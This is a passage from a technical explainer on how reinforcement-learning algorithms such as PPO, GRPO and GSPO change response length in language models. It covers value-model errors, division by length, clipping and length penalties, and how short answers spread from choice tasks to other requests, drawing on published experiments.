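| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% | Longer |
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% | Longer |

A blind guess is right half the time in all three two-option settings, yet responses were shorter with the weakest distractor than with the strongest. This is the closest evidence that the content of the options can affect length when their number is fixed. With weak distractors, the model also soon answered many questions correctly in every sample. All responses to those questions get the same reward, so their advantage is zero and the choice reward stops pushing length up or down.

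The effect of the number of options is harder to interpret, because much of the difference seems to come from whether the training format matches the test format. Training on ten options gave higher accuracy than training on two when the test had ten options, but lower accuracy when the test had two. On the two-option test, Llama scored 80.3% after training on two options and 77.0% after training on ten, while Qwen scored 77.6% and 68.7%. More options did reduce accidental rewards, where the answer is correct but the reasoning is flawed. These made up 24.1% of responses with two options and 9.5% with ten, in a sample that DeepSeek-V3.1 judged and people then checked.

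Guo and colleagues then built a method that repeatedly replaces weak distractors with ones that fool the model more often. In a second check, on medical exam questions, the method lowered the share of accidental rewards from 26.0% to 11.0%. Training on the revised questions raised average accuracy on five medical benchmarks by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, compared with training on the original questions. The paper highlights larger gains of about 3.2 points, but those are relative to the models before any reinforcement learning.

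For gamble prompts, these results suggest avoiding pairs in which one draw is obviously better. Choosing between a 90% and a 10% chance of $50 requires no arithmetic. Choosing between draws with certainty equivalents of $44 and $42 probably requires some, so reasoning is more likely to improve the choice. Guo and colleagues used exam-style questions, so their work doesn't test whether this would keep responses long on gambles.

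### When more reasoning stops helping

The covariance can also change sign as responses grow. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares policies that differ mainly in how strongly training discouraged long responses. The researchers trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and one of them also on code, without a KL penalty. They plotted accuracy against average length on four mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

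In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens. With no length penalty, it averaged more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. On the 2025 AIME, however, the same model improved steadily from 13.3% to 21.5% as responses grew longer, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 27.4% to 35.6%. The researchers suggest that even the models' longest responses may have been shorter than the best length for that harder test.

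Long responses still scored worse after the evaluation limit for the smallest model was doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so running out of room does not seem to be the main reason. Comparing the model's individual answers with its most common answer to each problem gave a better explanation. As responses got longer, the most common answer kept improving, but individual answers scattered more widely around it. Since reinforcement learning rewards individual answers, a model can lose reward by reasoning longer even while its most common answer gets better.

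If responses within one model follow the same curve, a correctness reward would lengthen those below the peak and shorten those above it. The same rule could then explain both the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the shortening in classification. The study doesn't establish that the curve holds within one model, because each point on its curves is a separately trained model. The best length for a simple gamble is probably far below 6,600 tokens, and could be a single token.

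For a given correlation between length and reward, a model's mean length changes faster, relative to its starting value, when its response lengths vary more. Early in training, the standard deviation of length among responses to one prompt was 1.10 times the mean for a 1.7-billion-parameter base model and 0.45 times the mean for a model trained on another model's long reasoning. With the same correlation and spread of rewards, the base model's mean length would change about 2.4 times as fast in relative terms.

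### Equal rewards produce drift

Now suppose that the short and long styles are both right 80% of the time. The covariance is zero, and the idealised update leaves mean length at 110 tokens. The choice reward neither preserves nor removes the long style. Real training uses samples, so individual updates will still change length. If a group of four contains two correct short responses, one correct long one and one wrong long one, the update favours the short style. The next group may favour the long style. Length can drift considerably this way, but equal rewards don't push it down rather than up, so a repeated fall across many runs needs another cause.

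One possible cause of length collapse is the model's initial mix of styles. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy as a mix of fixed styles whose shares change under reinforcement learning. Under the replicator equation, two styles with the same reward keep the same ratio. But under ordinary gradient ascent on the model's underlying scores, if two styles share the highest reward and some other style earns less, the ratio shifts further toward the more common one.

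Suppose that 50% of responses are short and correct, 30% are long and correct, and 20% are wrong, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. When wrong responses have fallen to 1%, the replicator equation gives shares of about 62% short and 37% long. Under the equations that Barzdukas and colleagues derive for ordinary gradient ascent, the shares are about 78% and 21%, and the average length of a correct response falls from 87.5 tokens to about 58. If the starting shares of short and long responses were swapped, the average would rise from 132.5 tokens to about 162. This effect amplifies the model's existing tendency, so it shortens responses only if the model already favours short ones. The result is for a toy policy, whereas a real language model's styles share parameters and change during training.

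Loss functions and explicit length penalties can also push length up or down. A developer could use the general rule from Soubki and colleagues to separate these influences from the reward. They could sample several responses per prompt, then calculate the covariance of length with the reward and with the change in each response's probability after an update. If both covariances are negative, short responses are probably becoming more likely because they contain better choices. If the covariance with the reward is close to zero and the other is clearly negative, the pressure must be coming from the training algorithm or from the starting mix of styles.

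## Which parts of the training algorithm push length down or up?

PPO and GRPO differ in how they turn one reward per response into an update for every token, and each has settings that can change response length even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

### The value model in PPO

PPO gives each token its own advantage. To do this it trains a value model, V, which reads the response so far and predicts the final reward. The temporal-difference error measures how much that prediction changes when the policy adds a token:

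δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here s_t is the prompt plus everything written before token t, r_t is the reward for token t, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, δ_t is simply the change in the prediction until the last token, where it is the reward minus the last prediction. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors from token t onward and gives less weight to the later ones:

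Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Both γ and λ shrink the later terms. Lowering γ changes the goal of training by making late rewards worth less, while lowering λ changes only how the algorithm estimates the advantage. At λ = 1 the sum reduces to the final reward minus V(s_t), which is a noisy estimate. The usual default of 0.95 reduces the noise by relying more on the value model, but it also makes the final reward fade with distance. A token 20 places before the end receives about 36% of it, and a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6%. The advantage estimates for early tokens in a long response therefore depend on the value model's predictions, and errors in those predictions can change length.

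In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) traced a length collapse to such errors. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without a KL anchor. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Output length fell significantly as soon as training started, and accuracy fell with it. Because the reward depended only on the final answer, the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

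Yuan and colleagues initialised their value model from a reward model, which is common practice in RLHF. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the earlier the text breaks off. The value model's predictions therefore rose through each response, which inflated the advantages of early tokens most. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy came to favour tokens from early in a response and so wrote shorter responses.

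An invented example shows how the same error could remove the explanation from an answer to the gamble prompt. Suppose the model has already written the correct letter and will earn a reward of 1 whether it stops or adds a 200-token explanation. An accurate value model predicts 1, which gives both continuations an advantage of zero. A badly initialised one predicts 0.5 because the text looks unfinished, and its prediction rises evenly to 1 during the explanation. Stopping then gives the end-of-response token an advantage of 0.5, while continuing gives the first word of the explanation only about 0.05 when λ is 0.95, because its advantage is a weighted sum of many increases of 0.0025. The update therefore favours stopping, although the reward is the same. With λ = 1, both tokens would get 0.5 and the preference would disappear.

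Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model alone, on responses from a fixed copy of the policy, until it predicted rewards well. The collapse no longer appeared after this change. They then used separate values of λ for the two models. They trained the value model with λ = 1, so that the final reward reached early tokens at full strength, and the policy with λ = 0.95, because noise does more harm there. They attribute PPO's poor performance to both the value model's bad starting point and the fading reward, but they explain the length collapse by the starting point. The table shows accuracy on AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

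| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained value model | 29.4% |
| PPO with both repairs | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

The comparison has no run with the second repair alone. The paper also highlights a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 49.0% comes from runs with twice the token limit, where GRPO scored 38.9%. Too much value pretraining also seemed to hurt accuracy. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 30.1% with 100 steps of pretraining and 25.1% with 150. The researchers attribute the drop to possible overfitting.

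In the RAGEN bandit, most of the reasoning disappeared but accuracy held up. Here the model needed its reasoning, and losing it left PPO far behind. GRPO has no value model, so this value-model fault can't explain why responses shortened in GRPO runs.

### Right answers and wrong answers in PPO

A second effect remains even if the value model starts well. In practice, PPO software averages the loss over the tokens of a response, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* analyses what this does to length. When λ is below 1, the average loss for a long response of T tokens is roughly proportional to

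−R / (T(1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. The full result also has an error term for small changes in the value model's predictions. Without that term, and with λ = 0.95, the exact version gives a right answer with R = 1 a loss of −0.64 if it has 20 tokens and −0.10 if it has 200. For a wrong answer with R = −1, the losses are +0.64 and +0.10. Training lowers the loss, so the researchers conclude that PPO favours brevity when the model is right and length when it is wrong.

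This argument compares the losses of finished responses, but an update can only change the probabilities of the tokens it sampled, so the theorem alone does not show whether length will rise or fall. The experiments support the conclusion more strongly. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell. When they then trained on small sets of AIME problems that the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time on average, accuracy rose while length fell, under both PPO and GRPO.

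The experiment with eight training problems used PPO on two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A correct boxed answer received a reward of 1, a wrong boxed answer received −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer received −1. The table compares each model before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
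|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.5B | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| MATH-500 | 7B | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.5B | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AIME 2024 | 7B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 1.5B | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| AMC 2023 | 7B | 89.4% | 88.1% | 5,674 | 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 1.5B | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
| MMLU-STEM | 7B | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1,093 | 701 |

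The researchers picked checkpoints with short responses and reasonable accuracy, so the table shows favourable moments in training. Even so, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on every mathematics benchmark, and the average rose only because of MMLU-STEM. This set of 3,018 multiple-choice questions on science and engineering is the part of the experiment closest to a choice task. On it, the smaller model's responses shrank by 68% and its accuracy rose by 12.5 points, while the larger model's responses shrank by 36% and its accuracy rose by 7.4 points, although both were trained only on mathematics problems. Some of the gain in accuracy may reflect better formatting, since the reward penalised missing answer boxes, but the experiment does not separate formatting from reasoning.

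### Division by length in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Its original formula then averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the group. Leaving out clipping, which limits the size of an update, the objective is

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t ρ_{i,t} A_i

where G is the number of responses in the group, |y_i| is the length of response i, and A_i is its advantage. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Each token therefore has a weight of A_i/|y_i|.

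| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, 20 tokens | Weight per token, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +0.05 | +0.005 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

If long answers are ten times the length of short ones, a short right answer gets ten times as much reinforcement per token as a long right answer, and a long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a short wrong answer gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO. It divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write, instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always or almost never gets right.

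In a comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, responses lengthened under both. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much longer than under Dr. GRPO. In this experiment, GRPO's bias therefore made responses too long rather than causing length collapse.

Switching to PPO doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divide the loss by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers kept this step from pretraining, where text comes in blocks of a fixed size and the divisor is constant.

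*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* disputes their reasoning on the grounds that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. But its own analysis finds that length is pushed in the same directions, so the disagreement is mainly about the explanation. A GRPO update raises the probability of ending a response where a right answer ended and lowers it where a wrong answer ended. When two right answers begin with different tokens, the first token of the shorter answer generally gets the larger update, again because of the division by length.

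### When the two pushes fail to cancel

The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the push toward short right answers and the push toward long wrong ones can offset each other, depending on how long the wrong answers are. Suppose the short and long styles from the two-style example are both right 80% of the time, and a single opening token selects the style. Right answers then have an advantage of 0.2 and wrong answers −0.8. If right and wrong answers within a style are equally long, then on average the pushes on the opening token cancel and dividing by length doesn't change the mix of styles.

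Now suppose wrong answers run half as long again, at 30 tokens in the short style and 300 in the long style. The average push on the opening token of the short style is

0.8 × 0.2/20 − 0.2 × 0.8/30 ≈ 0.0027

and for the long style it is 0.00027. Both are positive, but the short style's push is ten times as large, so the short style spreads without being more accurate. With a constant divisor both pushes would be zero.

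Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's right answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers 11,519. Those averages mix easy and hard problems, but the calculation compares responses to the same prompt. GRPO may widen the gap. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that wrong answers were longer than right ones when a 1.7-billion-parameter base model was trained with the original division. In a small check on 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212.

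The balance also changes if training leaves out wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that the division should favour short responses when training uses only right answers, and long ones when it uses only wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* tested part of this and found that a model trained only on right answers wrote shorter responses than one trained on both.

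### Clipping whole responses

The clearest case of a loss function causing collapse comes from Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO. GSPO replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

s_i = (π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x))^(1/|y_i|)

Here π_old is the policy that sampled the response. The exponent 1/|y_i| reintroduces division by length into the update. If the ratio moves too far from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes the entire response from the update, whereas GRPO removes only individual tokens.

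In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything else constant. Responses lengthened under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. The researchers point out that GSPO's clipping limits allowed slightly more movement for right answers than for wrong ones, so clipping removed more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominated the update, and little remained to offset their push toward shorter responses.

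They fixed this by multiplying each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division, and length stayed stable. The fix left the clipping in place, so the division was necessary for the collapse, but it was not sufficient, because GRPO also divides by length and did not collapse. The training data also affected length. GSPO shortened responses when the model trained on ViRL39k, a collection of science and reasoning questions with images, and lengthened them when the researchers added 17,000 mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning the mathematics problems required.

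The collapse had little effect on overall accuracy. Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, the model averaged 39.2% before training, 44.0% after GRPO, 43.6% after GSPO and 45.6% after the repaired method. A developer who tracked only average accuracy might not have noticed the collapse. The loss was concentrated in certain tasks, such as LogicVista, a test of visual logic, where GSPO scored 47.7% and the repaired method 53.7%.

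### When one token decides the style

Division by length has a particularly strong effect when a single token decides how long the response will be. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with a control token that selected either a short answer or long reasoning. The model first learned both styles from examples. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for a short correct answer, slightly less for a long correct answer, and −1 for any wrong answer.

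GRPO gives the control token, which selects the short or long style, a weight of 1/(T + 1) when T tokens follow it. Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model wrote about 1,000 tokens per MATH-500 problem in the short style and 6,400 in the long style. With the same advantage, choosing the short style would therefore produce an update more than six times as large as choosing the long style. Within 120 updates, the number of long responses fell below 10 in a batch of 1,024. The model then used the short style for both easy and hard problems.

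Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the control token a constant weight of 1/1,000 and averaging the loss over the other tokens separately. The share of long responses now rose at first, because they were more accurate, and fell later as short answers improved. The finished model used the long style on all AIME problems, 52% of MATH-500 problems and 13% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With a much larger weight of 0.5, the model settled on a style before the short style had time to improve.

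Both the uneven weights and the bonus for short right answers pushed toward the short style. But the model still produced long responses after the fix, even though the bonus remained. A choice task can contain a similar decision without any special tokens. A response to the gamble prompt will probably be short if it begins with "A" and long if it begins with "First".

### Other ways to set the divisor

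Dividing by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does, removes the length bias, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the updates are noisier. Another common method, from the DAPO algorithm, divides the whole group's loss by the group's total number of tokens. Every token in the group then has the same weight apart from its advantage, but longer responses have more influence because they contain more tokens.

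As *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) explains, giving every token equal weight makes the balance between right and wrong answers in the update depend on their lengths. If a group has two right answers of 20 tokens each and two wrong answers of 200 each, the wrong answers supply 400 of the 440 tokens, or 91% of the total weight. The update then mostly lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong answers. If the lengths were reversed, it would mostly reinforce the right answers.

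### Penalties and limits on length

Deliberate pressure toward brevity is sometimes too strong. In the earlier example with two options and random guessing, the long style scored 0.80 and the short style 0.60. If they use 200 and 20 tokens, a penalty of 0.001 per token cuts the long style's lead from 0.20 to 0.02. At 0.0012 per token, the short style gets more reward, and training will remove reasoning that improves the choice. Discounting the reward by a factor of γ per token can have the same effect. With γ = 0.999, the long style still leads by 0.655 to 0.588, but with γ = 0.998 it trails by 0.536 to 0.576.

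*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model may end its response early just to avoid a per-token penalty, and that no single penalty suits problems requiring different lengths. Discounting is safer in the paper's view, although it can shrink the reward for a correct answer that comes late until the model has too little incentive to reach it. The paper favors leaving the discount factor γ at 1 and setting λ below 1 to encourage brevity.

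Truncation is a simpler penalty, in which any response longer than a fixed limit earns zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, studied why it often lowers accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and found three problems in the training method:

- Cutting off responses made the advantages noisier, and GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation made the estimates worse. Normalising across the whole batch raised accuracy by about 3 points at a similar length.
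- Clipping often removed words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin new lines of reasoning, and the model's responses became less varied. Raising the upper clipping limit kept more of these words in the update.
- On nearly half the prompts, all 16 responses earned zero at the start. Later, the model got every response right on almost 40% of prompts. The researchers discarded both kinds of prompt and sampled replacements.

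The third problem also caused unintended shortening. Without the replacements, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, even though there was no penalty for using all 4,000. Liu, Dong and colleagues say the model overfitted to easy prompts. When every response to a prompt is right, each has zero advantage, so the effect of these prompts must be indirect, perhaps because they leave fewer useful prompts in each batch. With the replacements, length fell quickly and then rose again toward the limit.

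Together, the three changes cut average length from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 and slightly raised accuracy on all five mathematics benchmarks. But when the researchers applied a version of the method to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, using public training data, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Combining some of the new model's weights with the original's restored accuracy and kept responses 46% shorter than before.

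Prompts whose responses all earn the same reward are riskier when training includes a KL penalty, because the penalty then produces the only update. When *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* used GRPO on four problems the model never solved, its responses quickly fell below 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty. PPO had made the same model's responses longer on unsolvable problems.

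### What to inspect when length drops

When length falls although short responses don't contain better choices, these settings are worth checking.

| Setting | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of PPO's value model | Before training, predicted reward climbs steadily through each response | Train the value model first, on responses from the starting policy |
| λ for PPO's value model | Predictions early in long responses hardly reflect the final reward | λ = 1 for the value model, 0.95 to 0.99 for the policy |
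| Divisor in the loss, in GRPO and much PPO software | Right answers shrink while wrong ones grow | The same constant divisor for every response |
| Clipping of whole responses | Clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones | Multiply each response's loss by its length |
| Weight of the token that selects a style | One style almost disappears on easy and hard prompts alike | A fixed weight for that token |
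| Mix of prompts | Many prompts have responses that all earn the same reward | Replace those prompts with ones that have mixed results |
| Discount factor, token penalty or length limit | Long responses choose better but earn less | Move γ closer to 1, weaken the penalty or raise the limit |

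## Why would short answers spread from choice prompts to other requests?

A language model uses the same parameters to compute the chance of ending a response on every prompt, whether the user wants a choice between two gambles or an explanation of compound interest. Training that makes the model stop sooner on choice prompts can therefore make it stop sooner on other requests. If the training consists only of choice tasks, no example counteracts this, because none needs a longer answer.

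### A shared stopping rule

A toy calculation shows how short answers could spread. Suppose the log-odds of ending the response at each token are the sum of two adjustable numbers, one that applies to every prompt and one that applies only to prompts that list options. At the start, the chance of stopping is 0.5% per token on all prompts, so responses average 200 tokens. Choice training then raises the chance to 5% on prompts that list options, so responses to those prompts average 20 tokens.

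Both numbers affect choice prompts equally, so training raises them by the same amount, and each accounts for half of the increase in the log-odds of stopping. Only the first number affects other requests. For those requests, the chance of stopping rises to 1.6% and the average response falls from 200 tokens to about 62, even though training never included them.

If training also rewarded 200-token answers to ordinary requests, the first number would return to its old value and the second would account for the whole increase. This model can treat the two kinds of prompt differently, but training on choices alone doesn't reward it for doing so. Developers can add that incentive with a preference reward on general prompts or a KL penalty on unrelated ones. A real network has billions of parameters instead of two, so only experiments can show how far the shortening spreads.

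### Format specialisation

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) measured an extreme case in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model, on RTE, a dataset in which the model reads two sentences and answers "True" or "False" according to whether one follows from the other. During training, they also tested it on unrelated tasks, with a worked example in each prompt to show the kind of answer expected.

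After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its responses to requests for a German translation were also "True" or "False". Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation: the model overfits to the format of its training task, including the usual length and style of the answers.

Researchers also found that the model learned the format before the task. They shuffled the labels in a copy of the dataset, which left only the format to learn, and compared the resulting updates with those from the real data. At the start of training, the two sets of updates pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and by then the model was answering nearly all trivia questions with "True" or "False". Because the model learned the format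 first, stopping training early would probably not have preserved its performance on other tasks.

Their remedy, ProMoT, first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, which captures most of the format. It then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with the prompt attached. Users remove the soft prompt for any task that needs a different format. The table gives scores on RTE and on several tasks outside the training data, each on its own scale.

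| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the training task) | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| CB (similar task, similar format) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| WMT16 (English to German) | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's score on CB, where a short label was the right kind of answer. Formats other than short answers also spread. Fine-tuning on English–French translation cut the TriviaQA score from 19.02 to 3.15 when prompts contained four worked examples.

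With one worked example per prompt, a model trained on both RTE and translation stayed at 15.76 on TriviaQA but still fell to 0.44 on XSum. A little variety in the training data may therefore not protect kinds of answers that the data lacks.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a bare label on every example, even if the model would rarely have written one. A choice reward can reinforce only responses the model already samples. The model was also pretrained but had not been taught to follow instructions, so a modern chat model might change more slowly.

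### An instruction to answer briefly

A similar problem later appeared in vision-language models. InstructBLIP's training data included large sets of image questions with very short answers. When a user asked whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, the model answered "yes".

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) gives two reasons why InstructBLIP's short answers spread to other requests. The model's training prompts used a bare "Q: … A:" form that did not indicate how long the answer should be, so the model could overfit to short ones. Its developers also trained only a small module between the image encoder and the language model, and that module may have lacked the capacity to control length.

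For their own model, LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues trained the language model too and added the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to short-answer questions. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for the option's letter instead. The trained model answered "Yellow" to a question with the short-answer instruction and wrote a full paragraph when the user asked for detail. It also followed a format instruction that was not in its training data. Telling it to respond "Unanswerable" when an image lacked the necessary information raised the share of unanswerable questions it handled correctly from 11.1% to 67.8%.

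The scores on MME, which asks yes/no questions about images, and MM-Vet, which tests open-ended conversation, are weaker evidence that the instruction protected long answers. They come from a test with a 7-billion-parameter model in which short-answer data was added first and then the instruction.

| Training data | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Plus short-answer questions | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
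| Plus the format instruction | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

The short-answer data did not lower the conversation score. The instruction improved results on the short-answer test but did not raise the conversation score.

LLaVA-1.5 also had plenty of long responses to learn from, since about 30% of its training examples were conversations. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) counts roughly a quarter of the visual data as open-ended visual conversations and the rest as brief or restricted answers. The data contained both kinds of answer, and the instruction indicated which kind to give. In narrow choice training, every prompt would carry the instruction, so the model would never practise answering without it.

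### Does reinforcement learning do the same?

Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's other abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. As the model improved at its new task, reinforcement learning left its accuracy on six other benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it substantially.

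Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and so tends to find a solution close to the starting policy. In an idealised case, training removes the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. In the two-style example, this would raise the short style's share only from 50% to 53% and reduce mean length from 110 tokens to 105. The earlier replicator calculation gave a much larger fall because it held each style's accuracy fixed, so the model could increase its reward only by switching styles. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the conditions for their theorem.

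The six benchmarks test knowledge, common sense, coding and the ability to follow precise instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure response length or the quality of open-ended answers. They noted that a low benchmark score can reflect a mismatched format rather than lost ability, so they also measured how much training had changed the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised model scored 0.56. The supervised model had therefore changed in more than its answer format.

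Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested open-ended quality in *Retaining by Doing*. One of their training tasks was MMLU, a set of four-option general knowledge questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The others were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. After training, they measured how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat requests.

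| Training task | Model | Win rate before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama, 8B | 41.6% | 11.6% | 41.2% |
| MMLU | Qwen, 7B | 36.5% | 19.9% | 36.0% |
| IFEval | Llama, 8B | 41.6% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| IFEval | Qwen, 7B | 36.5% | 22.5% | 35.2% |
| Countdown | Llama, 8B | 41.6% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Countdown | Qwen, 7B | 36.5% | 0.4% | 34.6% |

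This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions can leave ordinary answers intact. A model that had started giving one-word replies to chat requests is very unlikely to have kept a win rate of 41%. But the MMLU prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, and Chen and colleagues do not report response length. The model's MMLU responses may never have become short, in which case there was no habit of short answers to spread to chat requests.

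The runs also included a KL anchor with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference to benchmark accuracy in most settings, but the AlpacaEval comparison did not include a run without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the protection against forgetting mainly to training on responses the model currently generates. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task required behaviour far from anything the policy already did.

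Response length can change a lot even when the policy changes little overall. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task, with the starting model as the first argument, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. With the starting model first, a policy that moves from an even mix of styles to 99% short responses has a KL divergence of only about 1.6. After reinforcement learning on MMLU, Chen and colleagues measured 4.1 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the units match, the Llama model's divergence is large enough to allow such a shift, even though its accuracy on other tasks fell by just 0.3 points.

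Reinforcement learning on one task has shortened responses on another. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, training on eight mathematics problems also made responses to multiple-choice science questions shorter and more accurate, so a benchmark that measures forgetting by accuracy would have shown an improvement.

### Making brevity depend on the prompt

A developer who wants short answers on choice prompts can end every such training prompt with "Reply with only the letter", which gives the model a cue for stopping early that other requests lack. However, the model then omits any written reasoning that would have improved its choices.

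In the toy stopping rule, the instruction adds a third number. If all three numbers rise equally, responses to other requests fall to about 92 tokens instead of 62, still far below the original 200. But if the model already follows the instruction and answers in 20 tokens before training, training doesn't raise any of the numbers, and responses to other requests stay at 200 tokens. The instruction therefore protects other requests most when the untrained model already follows it.

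Inoculation prompting relies on similar reasoning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training data that asks for an unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when people use the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated English requests in English, but often still in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

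The content of the instruction mattered. In an experiment on insecure code, a prompt that described the unwanted behaviour worked, but a similarly worded one that left it out did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts which elicit a trait more strongly inoculate against it better. A developer can easily check how strongly a prompt elicits brevity by measuring how often the untrained model replies with only a letter when told to.

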